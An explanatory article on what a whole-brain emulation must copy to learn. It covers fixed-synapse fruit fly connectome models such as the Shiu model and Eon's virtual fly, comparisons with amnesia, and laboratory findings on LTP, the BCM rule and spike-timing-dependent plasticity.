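# The unknown rules of synaptic plasticity in whole-brain emulation

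## What must a whole-brain emulation copy if it is to learn?

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model that works internally as one particular brain does, and so behaves as that brain would. In the usual proposal, technicians cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, image them under a microscope, reconstruct the cells and their connections from the images, and run the result as software. Much of the technical discussion goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop with neuroscientists and engineers. Nobody has finished a whole-brain emulation yet. *How far are we from human brain simulation* (Muir, 2026), written for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre, reported that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

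Someone who hears a new name and recalls it a week later has a slightly different brain than before, and neuroscientists generally look for much of that difference in the connections between brain cells. To keep learning, an emulation must therefore copy both the connections as they were when the brain was scanned and the rules by which activity changes them. Researchers have made great progress on mapping connections but only partly understand these rules.

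### Neurons, synapses and their strengths

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. An adult human has about 86 billion, a fruit fly about 140,000, and the roundworm *C. elegans* 302. Each neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down a long output fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. Most synapses sit on the receiving neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that collect its input. At a typical synapse, the arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage and so makes it more or less likely to spike. Neuroscientists call the sending side presynaptic and the receiving side postsynaptic.

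Synapses vary widely in strength. The strength of a synapse, also called its weight and written *w*, is the size of the effect that a spike in the sending neuron has on the receiving one. A connectome is a wiring diagram of all the neurons in a brain or brain region and the synapses between them. To run it as a simulation, a modeller has to assign a strength to every synapse.

Synapses change in strength with use, which is called synaptic plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds. For example, a synapse that has just passed on several spikes in a row may pass on the next one more weakly or more strongly, then recover. Long-term plasticity lasts for hours, days or longer, and learning seems to depend on it. "Plasticity" on its own usually means the long-term kind.

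### Emulating a brain and simulating one

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two ways in which a model can resemble its original. A simulation matches the outward results. An emulation matches them because it reproduces the causes at work inside the original, at some suitable level of description. A footnote in the roadmap gives the distinction a mathematical form. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t*, and let *I* be its input. The state develops by a function *f*:

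*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

The output is a function of the state, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its state develops according to the same function *f*, apart from a possible one-to-one relabelling of the states.

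No brain model could meet this standard exactly. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, with small initial differences growing until two copies diverge, and any measurement of a brain will contain small errors. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

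*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopted this distinction and illustrated it with a diary. A large language model trained on a person's diary will learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either contain the physical trace of the event or report that it had none.

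That example concerns an old memory, which is part of the state *x*, but forming new memories depends on *f*. If a modeller copied the state perfectly but got the part of *f* that governs synapses wrong, the model would recall the childhood event on its first day as the original did. From then on, it would learn different things from the same experiences.

### State and rule

A scan is meant to capture which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, but this is only part of a brain's state. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also include ion concentrations, the densities of receptors (the proteins that detect neurotransmitter) and patterns of phosphorylation, which are small chemical tags that alter what a protein does. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a scan to lose the ongoing pattern of firing, which is fleeting, and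 with it probably the memory of the time just before the scan. They do not think this is a fatal problem, because people have recovered after cold-water near-drownings in which their brain activity stopped for a while.

The rules describe how one state gives rise to the next. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a modeller need not understand how a brain produces thought if they have a database of its parts and know the "local update rules". They say that a complete inventory of a small nervous system, with the wiring and the electrical behaviour of every cell and synapse, would make full emulation possible "if all the update rules are known". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly divides the work into scanning (reading out one brain's state) and functionalization (finding the rules), and treats each as useless without the other.

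A brain's state can be learned only from that brain. A plasticity rule may apply to every synapse of a given type, in which case experiments on other brains could reveal it. But a rule describes how synapses change, and a still image of a brain contains at best indirect evidence of how that brain was changing.

Some rules govern how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, and others govern how activity alters synapses. In 1961, Caianiello called the corresponding equations "neuronic" and "mnemonic" and supposed that one could treat them separately because learning is much slower than firing. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this for simple models, but warn that in realistic ones voltage, calcium and electrical conductance interact so closely at the synapse that the separation is hard to maintain.

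A fixed-synapse model contains only the neuronic equations. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a whole brain emulated this way would probably amount to "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the disorder in which patients keep old memories but form no new ones. Such a mind might still hold a telephone number in memory for a moment, since working memory may consist of self-sustaining patterns of firing, and it might get used to a repeated noise, but it would form no long-term memory of either.

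### The general form of a plasticity rule

A plasticity rule is a function that gives the change in a synapse from the activity of its two neurons, its present state and any other signals that matter. In general form:

d*w*/d*t* = *F*(pre, post, *w*, *m*, *h*)

The left side is the rate at which the strength is changing. It is positive while the synapse strengthens and negative while it weakens. On the right side:

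- *pre* is the activity of the sending neuron, either the exact times of its spikes or just their rate.
- *post* is the activity of the receiving neuron. This may mean its spikes, or the voltage or calcium level in the stretch of dendrite next to the synapse.
- *w* appears on both sides because the change may depend on how strong the synapse already is.
- *m* stands for third factors, signals such as the brain chemical dopamine that come from outside the pair of neurons and help decide whether their activity leads to lasting change.
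- *h* is the hidden state, meaning everything else inside the synapse that affects its next change without showing in its present strength. Two synapses with equal *w* and different *h* can respond differently to identical firing. The hidden state also changes over time, so a complete model needs a second rule for *h* itself.

Published models define *F* in very different ways. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the tradition to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that neurons firing at the same time start a lasting change in the connection between them. The simplest rules use pre, post and *w* and have no hidden state, while some of the most detailed models follow more than 30 chemical substances inside one synapse. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, biologists had linked about 200 chemical species to plasticity, though the two think that many of these may be redundant ways of carrying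 out a few core functions.

An invented example shows how much *F* matters. Suppose a synapse starts with a strength of 1.0, in arbitrary units. Over the next hour, the two neurons fire together 50 times, and the sending neuron fires alone another 100 times. Under rule A, each joint firing adds 0.01 and nothing else changes the strength. Under rule B, each joint firing adds 0.01 and each lone spike of the sender subtracts 0.01. The final strength is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 under rule A and 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 under rule B. The same synapse, with the same spikes, ends the hour three times as strong under A as under B. A perfect scan at the start of the hour would have shown 1.0 in both cases.

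Two rules can also give similar results at first but very different results later. Under rule C, each joint firing adds one hundredth of the distance between the present strength and a ceiling of 2.0. The first joint firing adds 0.01, as under rule A. After 50 joint firings, the strength is 1.5 under rule A and about 1.4 under rule C, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. After 500, it is 6.0 under rule A and just under 2.0 under rule C.

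Such differences spread through a network because a synapse's strength affects when the receiving neuron fires. Those spikes count as postsynaptic at this synapse and as presynaptic at the thousands of synapses the neuron makes on other cells, so the strengths of those synapses change too.

The equation also applies only to synapses that already exist, but brains grow new synapses and remove old ones. Sandberg and Bostrom cite imaging of adult brains in which dendritic spines, the tiny knobs that carry many synapses, could change within hours to days, though most stayed stable for months. A model that includes this process needs further rules for where a synapse may appear and when it disappears.

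### The level of detail in the 2008 roadmap

How much biology *F* must include depends on how finely the model represents the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt an eleven-level scale from workshop participant John Fiala and estimate how much memory a human emulation would need at most of those levels. The middle levels are as follows.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory for a human brain (2008 estimate) |
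|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and the changing states of their synapses | 8,000 terabytes |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the cell | 10,000 terabytes |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism | 1 million terabytes |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10 million terabytes |

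In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might have to go down to levels 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. Fiala thought that emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that the chemistry contributes. These were the guesses of a small group, as the roadmap lists only thirteen participants.

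The poll rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a computer, one can ignore the electric currents in the chips and follow only the logical operations, because the operations do not depend on the fine detail of the currents. The brain may have a similar cut-off, below which detail can be ignored. It might lie at the synapse, for example, if a simplified model of how the chemistry affects signals and strengths could stand in for the chemistry itself. *F* would then be a compact formula with a few stored numbers per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off at any scale.

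The level 4 estimate assumes 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, so every extra byte stored per synapse adds 1,000 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom had no firm figure for how many numbers a synapse needs. They thought it very likely that storing strength alone is not enough and that a handful of variables would cover most of the plasticity documented by then. They left open whether a model must follow the full chain of chemical reactions, and whether it must include gene activity, on which long-lasting changes depend. This was expert judgement in 2008, and they offered no test of it.

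Their requirements also depend on how long the emulation will run. The growth of new neurons takes more than a week, so they thought a model meant to work faithfully for a few days could ignore it. But they considered the reshaping of dendrites and synapses likely to matter for learning, even in an adult brain.

### Plasticity in the 2025 criteria

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models in a table with a column for plasticity. The column starts with a completely static network, followed by short-term plasticity and then more extensive rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the order and interval of two neurons' spikes determine how the synapse changes. It ends with "full dynamic plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections". This last entry is in the row labelled "Minimal brain emulation", which also lists a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell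 types and neurons divided into several compartments.

Going by the row's "minimal" label, a model without full plasticity would not count as an emulation. But the caption ties the minimum to the entries in bold type, not to the row. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a laxer minimum of approximately all neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, at least point neurons (which have no spatial structure) and a time resolution fine enough for spikes. This list omits plasticity, and point neurons are one row above the "minimal" row in the table. By the website's list, a fixed-synapse model could pass as a minimal emulation of a brain that learns.

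Schons, who co-wrote the report, requires more in his introduction for newcomers, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. His "biologically faithful" emulation must include the complete growth and pruning of connections, though he grants that the field has no official definition. The disagreement is largely about terminology, since none of these authors thinks that a model with fixed synapses can form lasting memories.

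None of the criteria specifies which plasticity rules a model should use. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their preface that they offer "only a glimpse into the vast topics of neuromodulation and neuroplasticity". Neuromodulation is the action of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond. In their pages on synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues cover the main families of rules in one paragraph. They explain that data are scarce because long-term changes unfold over hours to days, through chains of molecular reactions that researchers struggle to follow in living tissue.

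Their estimates of computing power have the same gap. They calculate how much is needed to run a worm, fly, mouse and human brain in two versions, one with very simple neurons and one with five-compartment neurons and short-term plasticity. Both versions leave out long-term plasticity, and they state that the resulting emulations could not form new memories.

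## What can a brain model do if its synapses never change?

The best evidence comes from the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers have mapped its whole brain, and most models built from the maps keep every synapse fixed. Biologists also know what many of its neurons do, so they can check a simulation cell by cell.

### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Most recent fly simulations build on a model by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. The model uses 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female's brain. The connectome gives the number of synapses from any neuron to any other, but not their strength, and it shows only indirectly whether they excite or inhibit.

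To decide whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, Shiu and colleagues used existing software that estimates from the microscope images which neurotransmitter a synapse releases. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and treated all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by 0.275 millivolts (mV), a single constant for the entire brain. A connection of ten excitatory synapses therefore has *w* = 2.75 mV, and one of ten inhibitory synapses has *w* = −2.75 mV. Nobody had measured this constant, so they chose the value at which sugar-sensing neurons, firing 100 times a second, drove one feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. It was the model's only free parameter, as the others came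 from earlier recordings and models of flies.

Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its input, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 mV. A second variable, *g*, holds the input that has recently arrived:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

Time is in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts. When a sending neuron fires, *g* in the receiving neuron jumps by *w* after a delay of 1.8 ms and then fades. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and does not respond to input for 2.2 ms. Under these equations, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV. A resting neuron is 7 mV below the threshold, so to fire it needs spikes through about 160 synapses at once, or many smaller inputs close together in time.

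The equations never change *w*, so *F* in the general plasticity rule is zero at every synapse. The simulated fly responds to its thousandth taste of sugar as it did to its first, apart from random variation in the input.

### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

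They then tested the model against living flies, engineered so that light switches on one type of neuron at a time, for 106 types in the brain's feeding region. In the model, 11 of the types made MN9 fire, and 10 of those 11 moved the proboscis in real flies. Only 4 of the other 95 did. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction, but in the simulation these neurons suppressed feeding. Experiments confirmed this, and also that, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not suppress the response to very strong sugar.

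A second set of tests concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group activated that neuron in the model, and imaging of live flies showed the same, although the synapse counts suggest that both groups should activate it.

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with experiment. Most were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a type of neuron responds to a taste or makes MN9 fire, so the score does not mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's brain activity or behaviour. The 106 cell types in the light experiment make up most of the total, and most of those were easy to predict because few cell types move the proboscis at all. Answering "no" for every type would have been right 92 times out of 106, against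 101 for the model. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%. None of the tests concerned whether a response changes with experience.

Raising or lowering the strength constant by 30% reduced the accuracy only slightly, to 88% and 85%. Changing the signs of connections mattered more. When Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The model also failed in ways unrelated to learning. Its neurons are silent until something drives them, so inhibiting them at rest has no effect, and it leaves out the slower chemical signals that some neurons use. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) retested 13 of the published results in a version without connections of fewer than five synapses. Eight held up fully, three held up partly, and two failed.

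### The Eon fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly brain to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

Eon soon published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is the Shiu model, and Philip Shiu was on the team. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms, in a loop:

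1. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
3. The software reads the firing of a few chosen neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts it into simple instructions.
4. The body moves for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses.

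The team chose the links in the third step by hand. Two neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, set the steering, another sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The team also had to decide how sharply the body should turn for a given firing rate, and called such choices "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, then move the legs. The simulated fly also has a visual system taken from another model, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

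Eon says that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" from its simulated fly. It also warns that the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behavior.

The strongest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, had seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies objected that the body model could already walk and groom, so the brain model served only as a switch, and almost any signal, even a random one, could produce what looked like fly behaviour in such a body. It also objected that reaching the food is a poor test of an emulation, which should match the firing patterns inside a real fly's brain. Finally, it argued that an upload in the usual sense would carry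 one individual's memories, whereas this was a generic model.

Eon largely concedes the first objection in its own account. The second has experimental support. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues got a worm's connectome to walk a fly's body realistically by training the link between them. The point about memories bears most directly on plasticity. A fly can walk to food, groom and eat without having learned anything, so the video would have looked the same whether or not the model could learn.

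### The male fly connectome and its demonstrations

FlyWire covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for its legs. The *Male CNS Connectome* covers both in a single male fly, with about 166,700 neurons. Janelia Research Campus in Virginia made the map with Google, which announced it on 3 September 2026 in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

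The next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of the simulated connectome moving a fly around *Minecraft*. According to *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026), others had made it play *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, park a car and trade bitcoin within two weeks.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find. In most of them, he found no complete path from sensation through the connectome to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that the fly had been trained on one song and could not play others. Some makers had trained a separate program to interpret the connectome's activity, and others had adjusted its connections to fit the task.

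Training changes a network's synapses, but it does not make the network learn as a fly does. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), for example, kept the male fly's pattern of connections and trained their strengths on addition and language tasks. An optimisation program adjusted the strengths using the network's errors, rather than whatever rule the fly's own synapses follow.

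*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), the documentation of a hobby project, describes a problem that arose before learning was involved. The project connected a webcam to the connectome of a male fly, using the Shiu model's settings. The visual signal died out a few steps from the eye, because a real fly's early visual neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of firing spikes. The fix was to skip those stages and feed the signal in further along.

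Other groups are working to replace the borrowed walking controllers. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the wiring of the nerve cord and traced its walking rhythm to a circuit of three neurons. In November, a Janelia team presented a machine-learning model that links the connectome to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles. When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn, the activity of its descending neurons resembled that in real flies, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026).

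### What fixed synapses can support

Fixed wiring can support innate behaviour. The best evidence is *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026). They simulated a female fly's brain and nerve cord with the Shiu model's settings, without any training, and put the network in a virtual body. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources and reached 95% of them. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached 18%.

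The wiring contributed less to this than the scores suggest. A hand-written rule set the turning direction from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and only seven passed. One of the failures was the escape jump, which relies partly on electrical synapses that the connectome does not include.

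A network with fixed synapses can also hold information in its activity, but only until that activity stops. The fly's sense of direction depends on a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the animal turns, and a model similar in design to Shiu's has reproduced this.

Such activity can also go wrong. Minnick and colleagues looked at the Kenyon cells, which represent odours in the fly's learning centre. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of them. In the simulation, they were silent until a faint input arrived. About two-thirds then fired, and they kept firing after the input stopped. The network had in a sense stored the fact that an input had arrived, but it could barely tell odours apart, because 90% of the most active cells were the same for both odours tested. *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes a similar loop and attributes it to the simplified neurons, which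 never tire. A modeller could make them tire without changing any synapses.

Short-term plasticity gives a network another kind of brief memory. The usual explanation for a synapse that weakens during a burst of spikes is that it runs low on neurotransmitter that is ready for release. Let *R* be the fraction still available. Each spike releases a share *u* of it, and between spikes the supply recovers:

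d*R*/d*t* = (1 − *R*) / *τ*

If *u* is one half and *τ* is 0.8 seconds, four spikes in quick succession release about 50%, 25%, 13% and 6% of the full supply, so the fourth has an eighth of the effect of the first. Four seconds later, the synapse has recovered almost completely. Other synapses strengthen during a burst, mainly because calcium builds up in the sending terminal, so each spike releases a larger share.

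A model can include short-term plasticity and still count as a fixed-synapse model in the sense that matters for learning, because *R* always returns to the same resting value and the long-term strength doesn't change. The Shiu model leaves it out, so each spike along a given connection has the same effect. Short-term plasticity could let a fixed-synapse mind get used to a repeated noise.

If memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, a fixed-synapse copy of a person would also never forget anything the scan had captured.

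### What it loses

A model with fixed synapses cannot retain anything beyond the network's current activity, because it has nowhere to store a lasting change. In a version of the fly model whose learning-centre synapses could change, Asis paired an odour with simulated punishment 30 times, and the network stopped treating the odour as attractive. In the same experiment with the learning rule switched off, the response hardly changed.

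Skills would be fixed too. A copy of a pianist could play the pieces she knew at the time of the scan, but it could not learn new ones by practicing.

The copy would also be unable to unlearn. An animal that has learned to fear a tone because a shock follows it will gradually stop reacting if the tone keeps coming without the shock. The evidence suggests that this process, called extinction, is largely new learning that suppresses the old fear, since the fear often returns later. A copy of a person scanned soon after a dog attack might stay afraid of dogs no matter how many friendly ones it met.

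Losing slow adaptation might cause trouble soonest. When you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the other way by the same amount, which keeps the image steady. New glasses change the amount needed, and the brain recalibrates the reflex over hours or days, using the cerebellum. An emulation would start in a new body, probably with different eyes and limbs, and with fixed synapses it could not recalibrate its movements to suit them. Engineers would have to match the body to the brain very precisely.

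### Comparison with amnesia

Sandberg and Bostrom compared a human emulation of this kind to a patient with anterograde amnesia, but such patients can learn a good deal. The best known is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953, to treat his epilepsy, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with nearby tissue. The hippocampus is essential for forming new conscious memories. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had taken place.

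The psychologist Brenda Milner asked Molaison to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this difficult at first and improve with practice. Molaison improved over three days and kept the skill from one day to the next, although he did not remember doing the task before. Other patients with similar damage have learned to read mirror-reversed text, or to blink at a tone that comes just before a puff of air to the eye. Molaison even learned a few facts, and could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation.

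Molaison could do these things because synapses elsewhere in his brain could still change. A fixed-synapse copy of a healthy person would have an intact hippocampus but no lasting plasticity there or anywhere else. It would keep the person's existing memories, whereas Molaison also lost memories from the years before his surgery. But while it might get a little better at tracing the star during a single session, as long as the neural activity lasted, on the third day it would be as clumsy as on the first.

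## How does firing change a synapse in laboratory experiments?

In the Shiu model of the fly, *F* is zero at every synapse. A brain model that learns needs a different *F*, and most candidates come from one kind of experiment. Researchers measure how strongly one neuron affects another, make the neurons fire in a chosen pattern for a few seconds or minutes, and then measure the connection again.

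### Hebb's proposal and the discovery of LTP

In 1949, without such measurements, Hebb proposed that if cell A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" cell B, some growth or metabolic change makes A better at firing B. The popular summary, "cells that fire together wire together", leaves out the order of firing, which later proved important. A cell that helps to fire another must fire slightly before it. Tyulmankov (2024) points out in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* that Hebb also did not explain how synapses weaken.

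Bliss and Lømo (1973), in *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area*, gave the first detailed evidence that a short burst of activity can strengthen synapses in the brain for hours. In anaesthetised rabbits, they stimulated the perforant path, a bundle of fibres that enters the hippocampus, and recorded from the granule cells on which those fibres form synapses. Granule cells lie in a layer, so one electrode outside them can record the summed response of many cells. Bliss and Lømo first sent a single test pulse every few seconds to get a baseline. They then sent a train of pulses, either 10 to 20 a second for 10 to 15 seconds or 100 a second for 3 to 4 seconds, before resuming the test pulses.

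In 15 of 18 rabbits, the response to the test pulse grew and stayed larger for between 30 minutes and 10 hours. Neuroscientists now call this long-term potentiation, or LTP. Bliss and Lømo measured the rise in the cells' voltage, the size of their joint spike, and how soon that spike came. The voltage response grew in 43% of the experiments, the spike grew in 40%, and the spike came sooner in 57%. All three changed together in only 29%. Because the spike sometimes changed when the voltage response did not, Bliss and Lømo concluded that the synapses had become stronger and that, separately, the granule cells had become easier to fire. A rule that changes only *w* would leave out the change in the cells.

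At first, the experimenters stimulated one side of the brain and used the other for comparison, but they worried that a train of pulses might alter the electrode itself and so increase the current it delivered. Bliss (2024) recalls in *Pursuing Synaptic Plasticity From Cortex to LTP in the Hippocampus* that they then used one electrode to send test pulses to two recording sites and a separate electrode to deliver the train near only one of them.

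Bliss also recalls that back in London, he and Lømo repeatedly failed to produce LTP again, although they used similar rabbits and the same anaesthetic and saw the same baseline responses. They now suspect that the English rabbits were stressed. Bliss's attempts in slices of the same brain region failed too, and researchers later learned that LTP appears there only if they block the inhibitory synapses. LTP is real, and in rats it can last up to a year, but from the start the same stimulation could produce a large change or none, depending on the state of the tissue.

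### From a spike to a stronger synapse

Biologists have since worked out much of the chain of events at the most studied type of synapse, which uses the neurotransmitter glutamate. Glutamate acts on two main kinds of receptor in the receiving neuron. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them and let in a current that raises the voltage. Their number largely determines the synapse's strength. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but at the neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks their channel, and it leaves only if something has already raised the voltage.

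An NMDA receptor therefore opens only when the sending neuron has just released glutamate and the receiving neuron is already active, so neuroscientists call it a coincidence detector. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) use this to explain two features of LTP in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* LTP is specific to the synapses that were active, because only those have glutamate on their receptors. It is also associative, meaning that a weak input can strengthen if a strong input to the same neuron raises the voltage at the right time.

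Open NMDA receptors admit calcium. A large, brief rise in calcium activates enzymes called kinases, which attach phosphate tags to other proteins. The best known is calcium/calmodulin-dependent protein kinase II, or CaMKII. This tagging leads to more AMPA receptors at the synapse. The receptors drift along the membrane until proteins opposite the release site trap them. The head of the spine, whose size correlates with the number of AMPA receptors, also grows. Some synapses start with NMDA receptors but no working AMPA receptors. These "silent" synapses have almost no effect on a resting neuron until LTP adds them.

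Long-term depression, or LTD, often begins at the same NMDA receptors. A smaller but longer rise in calcium favours phosphatases, enzymes that remove phosphate tags. The synapse then loses AMPA receptors, and the spine tends to shrink. This NMDA-receptor pathway is the best understood, but other forms of LTD and LTP use different receptors.

Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether LTP mainly adds receptors on the receiving side or increases the release of neurotransmitter on the sending side. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term potentiation*, describe growing agreement that both happen, depending on how the experimenter induces LTP. The difference matters to a modeller because the two changes affect a series of spikes differently. Take a synapse that releases a quarter of its available neurotransmitter at each spike, so that four quick spikes release 25%, 19%,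 14% and 11% of the full supply. Doubling the receptors doubles the effect of all four. If the released share doubles instead, the supply runs down faster, so the first spike has twice its original effect and the fourth has little more than half of its original effect. A test with single pulses would show the same LTP in both cases.

### Rules that depend on firing rates

The simplest mathematical version of Hebb's idea uses only firing rates:

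Δ*w* = *η* *x* *y*

Here *x* is the firing rate of the sending neuron, *y* is that of the receiving neuron, and *η* is the learning rate, a small constant. Firing rates cannot be negative, so *w* can only grow. A stronger synapse also makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse further, and the rule sets no limit on this growth.

In 1982, Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed a remedy, now known as the BCM rule, to explain how neurons in the visual cortex come to prefer particular patterns. A common version is:

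d*w*/d*t* = *η* *x* *y* (*y* − *θ*)

*θ* = recent average of *y*²

Active synapses weaken when the receiving neuron fires below a threshold rate *θ* and strengthen when it fires above *θ*. The threshold rises and falls with the neuron's recent activity. Suppose we measure the firing rate *y* in units of some normal rate, and the neuron has been firing at 1 for long enough that *θ* is also 1. If a new input drives it to 1.5, the synapse strengthens at a rate of *ηx* × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75*ηx*. If the neuron keeps firing at 1.5, *θ* climbs to 2.25, and the same activity changes the synapse at a rate of *ηx* × 1.5 × (−0.75), or about −1.1*ηx*. This weakening brings the neuron back towards its normal rate.

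Experiments support the first half of the rule. In 1992, Dudek and Bear found that hundreds of pulses at about one a second weakened synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, whereas faster stimulation strengthened them. Earlier activity can also make a synapse easier or harder to change later, an effect neuroscientists call metaplasticity. The BCM threshold is one simple model of it. In the general form of a plasticity rule, *θ* would be part of the hidden state.

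The BCM rule does not depend on the timing of individual spikes. If two neurons each fire ten times a second, the rule gives the same result whether the sender always fires just before the receiver or just after.

### The order of two spikes

Markram and colleagues showed in 1997 that the order of firing matters. They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the receiving neuron repeatedly fired 10 milliseconds after the sender's signal arrived, the connection strengthened. When it fired 10 milliseconds before, the connection weakened. Spikes 100 milliseconds apart had no effect, and neither did the input alone or the receiving neuron's spikes alone. The receiving neuron's spikes could affect the synapse because they spread back into the dendrites as well as down the axon. In the dendrites, they raise the voltage and help to unplug the NMDA receptors.

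A year later, Bi and Poo, in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, measured how the effect depends on the interval between the two neurons' firing. They grew neurons from embryonic rats in a dish for one to two weeks and recorded from connected pairs. They made both neurons in a pair fire once a second for a minute, keeping the interval fixed. They then compared the current through the connection before the pairing with the current 20 to 30 minutes afterwards.

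When the receiving neuron fired within 15 ms after the input, the connection strengthened by an average of 48%, and 13 of 14 connections strengthened. When it fired 3 to 30 ms before the input, the connection weakened by an average of 18% across 12 connections. Both effects faded quickly at longer intervals and were nearly absent beyond about 20 ms. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors prevented both changes.

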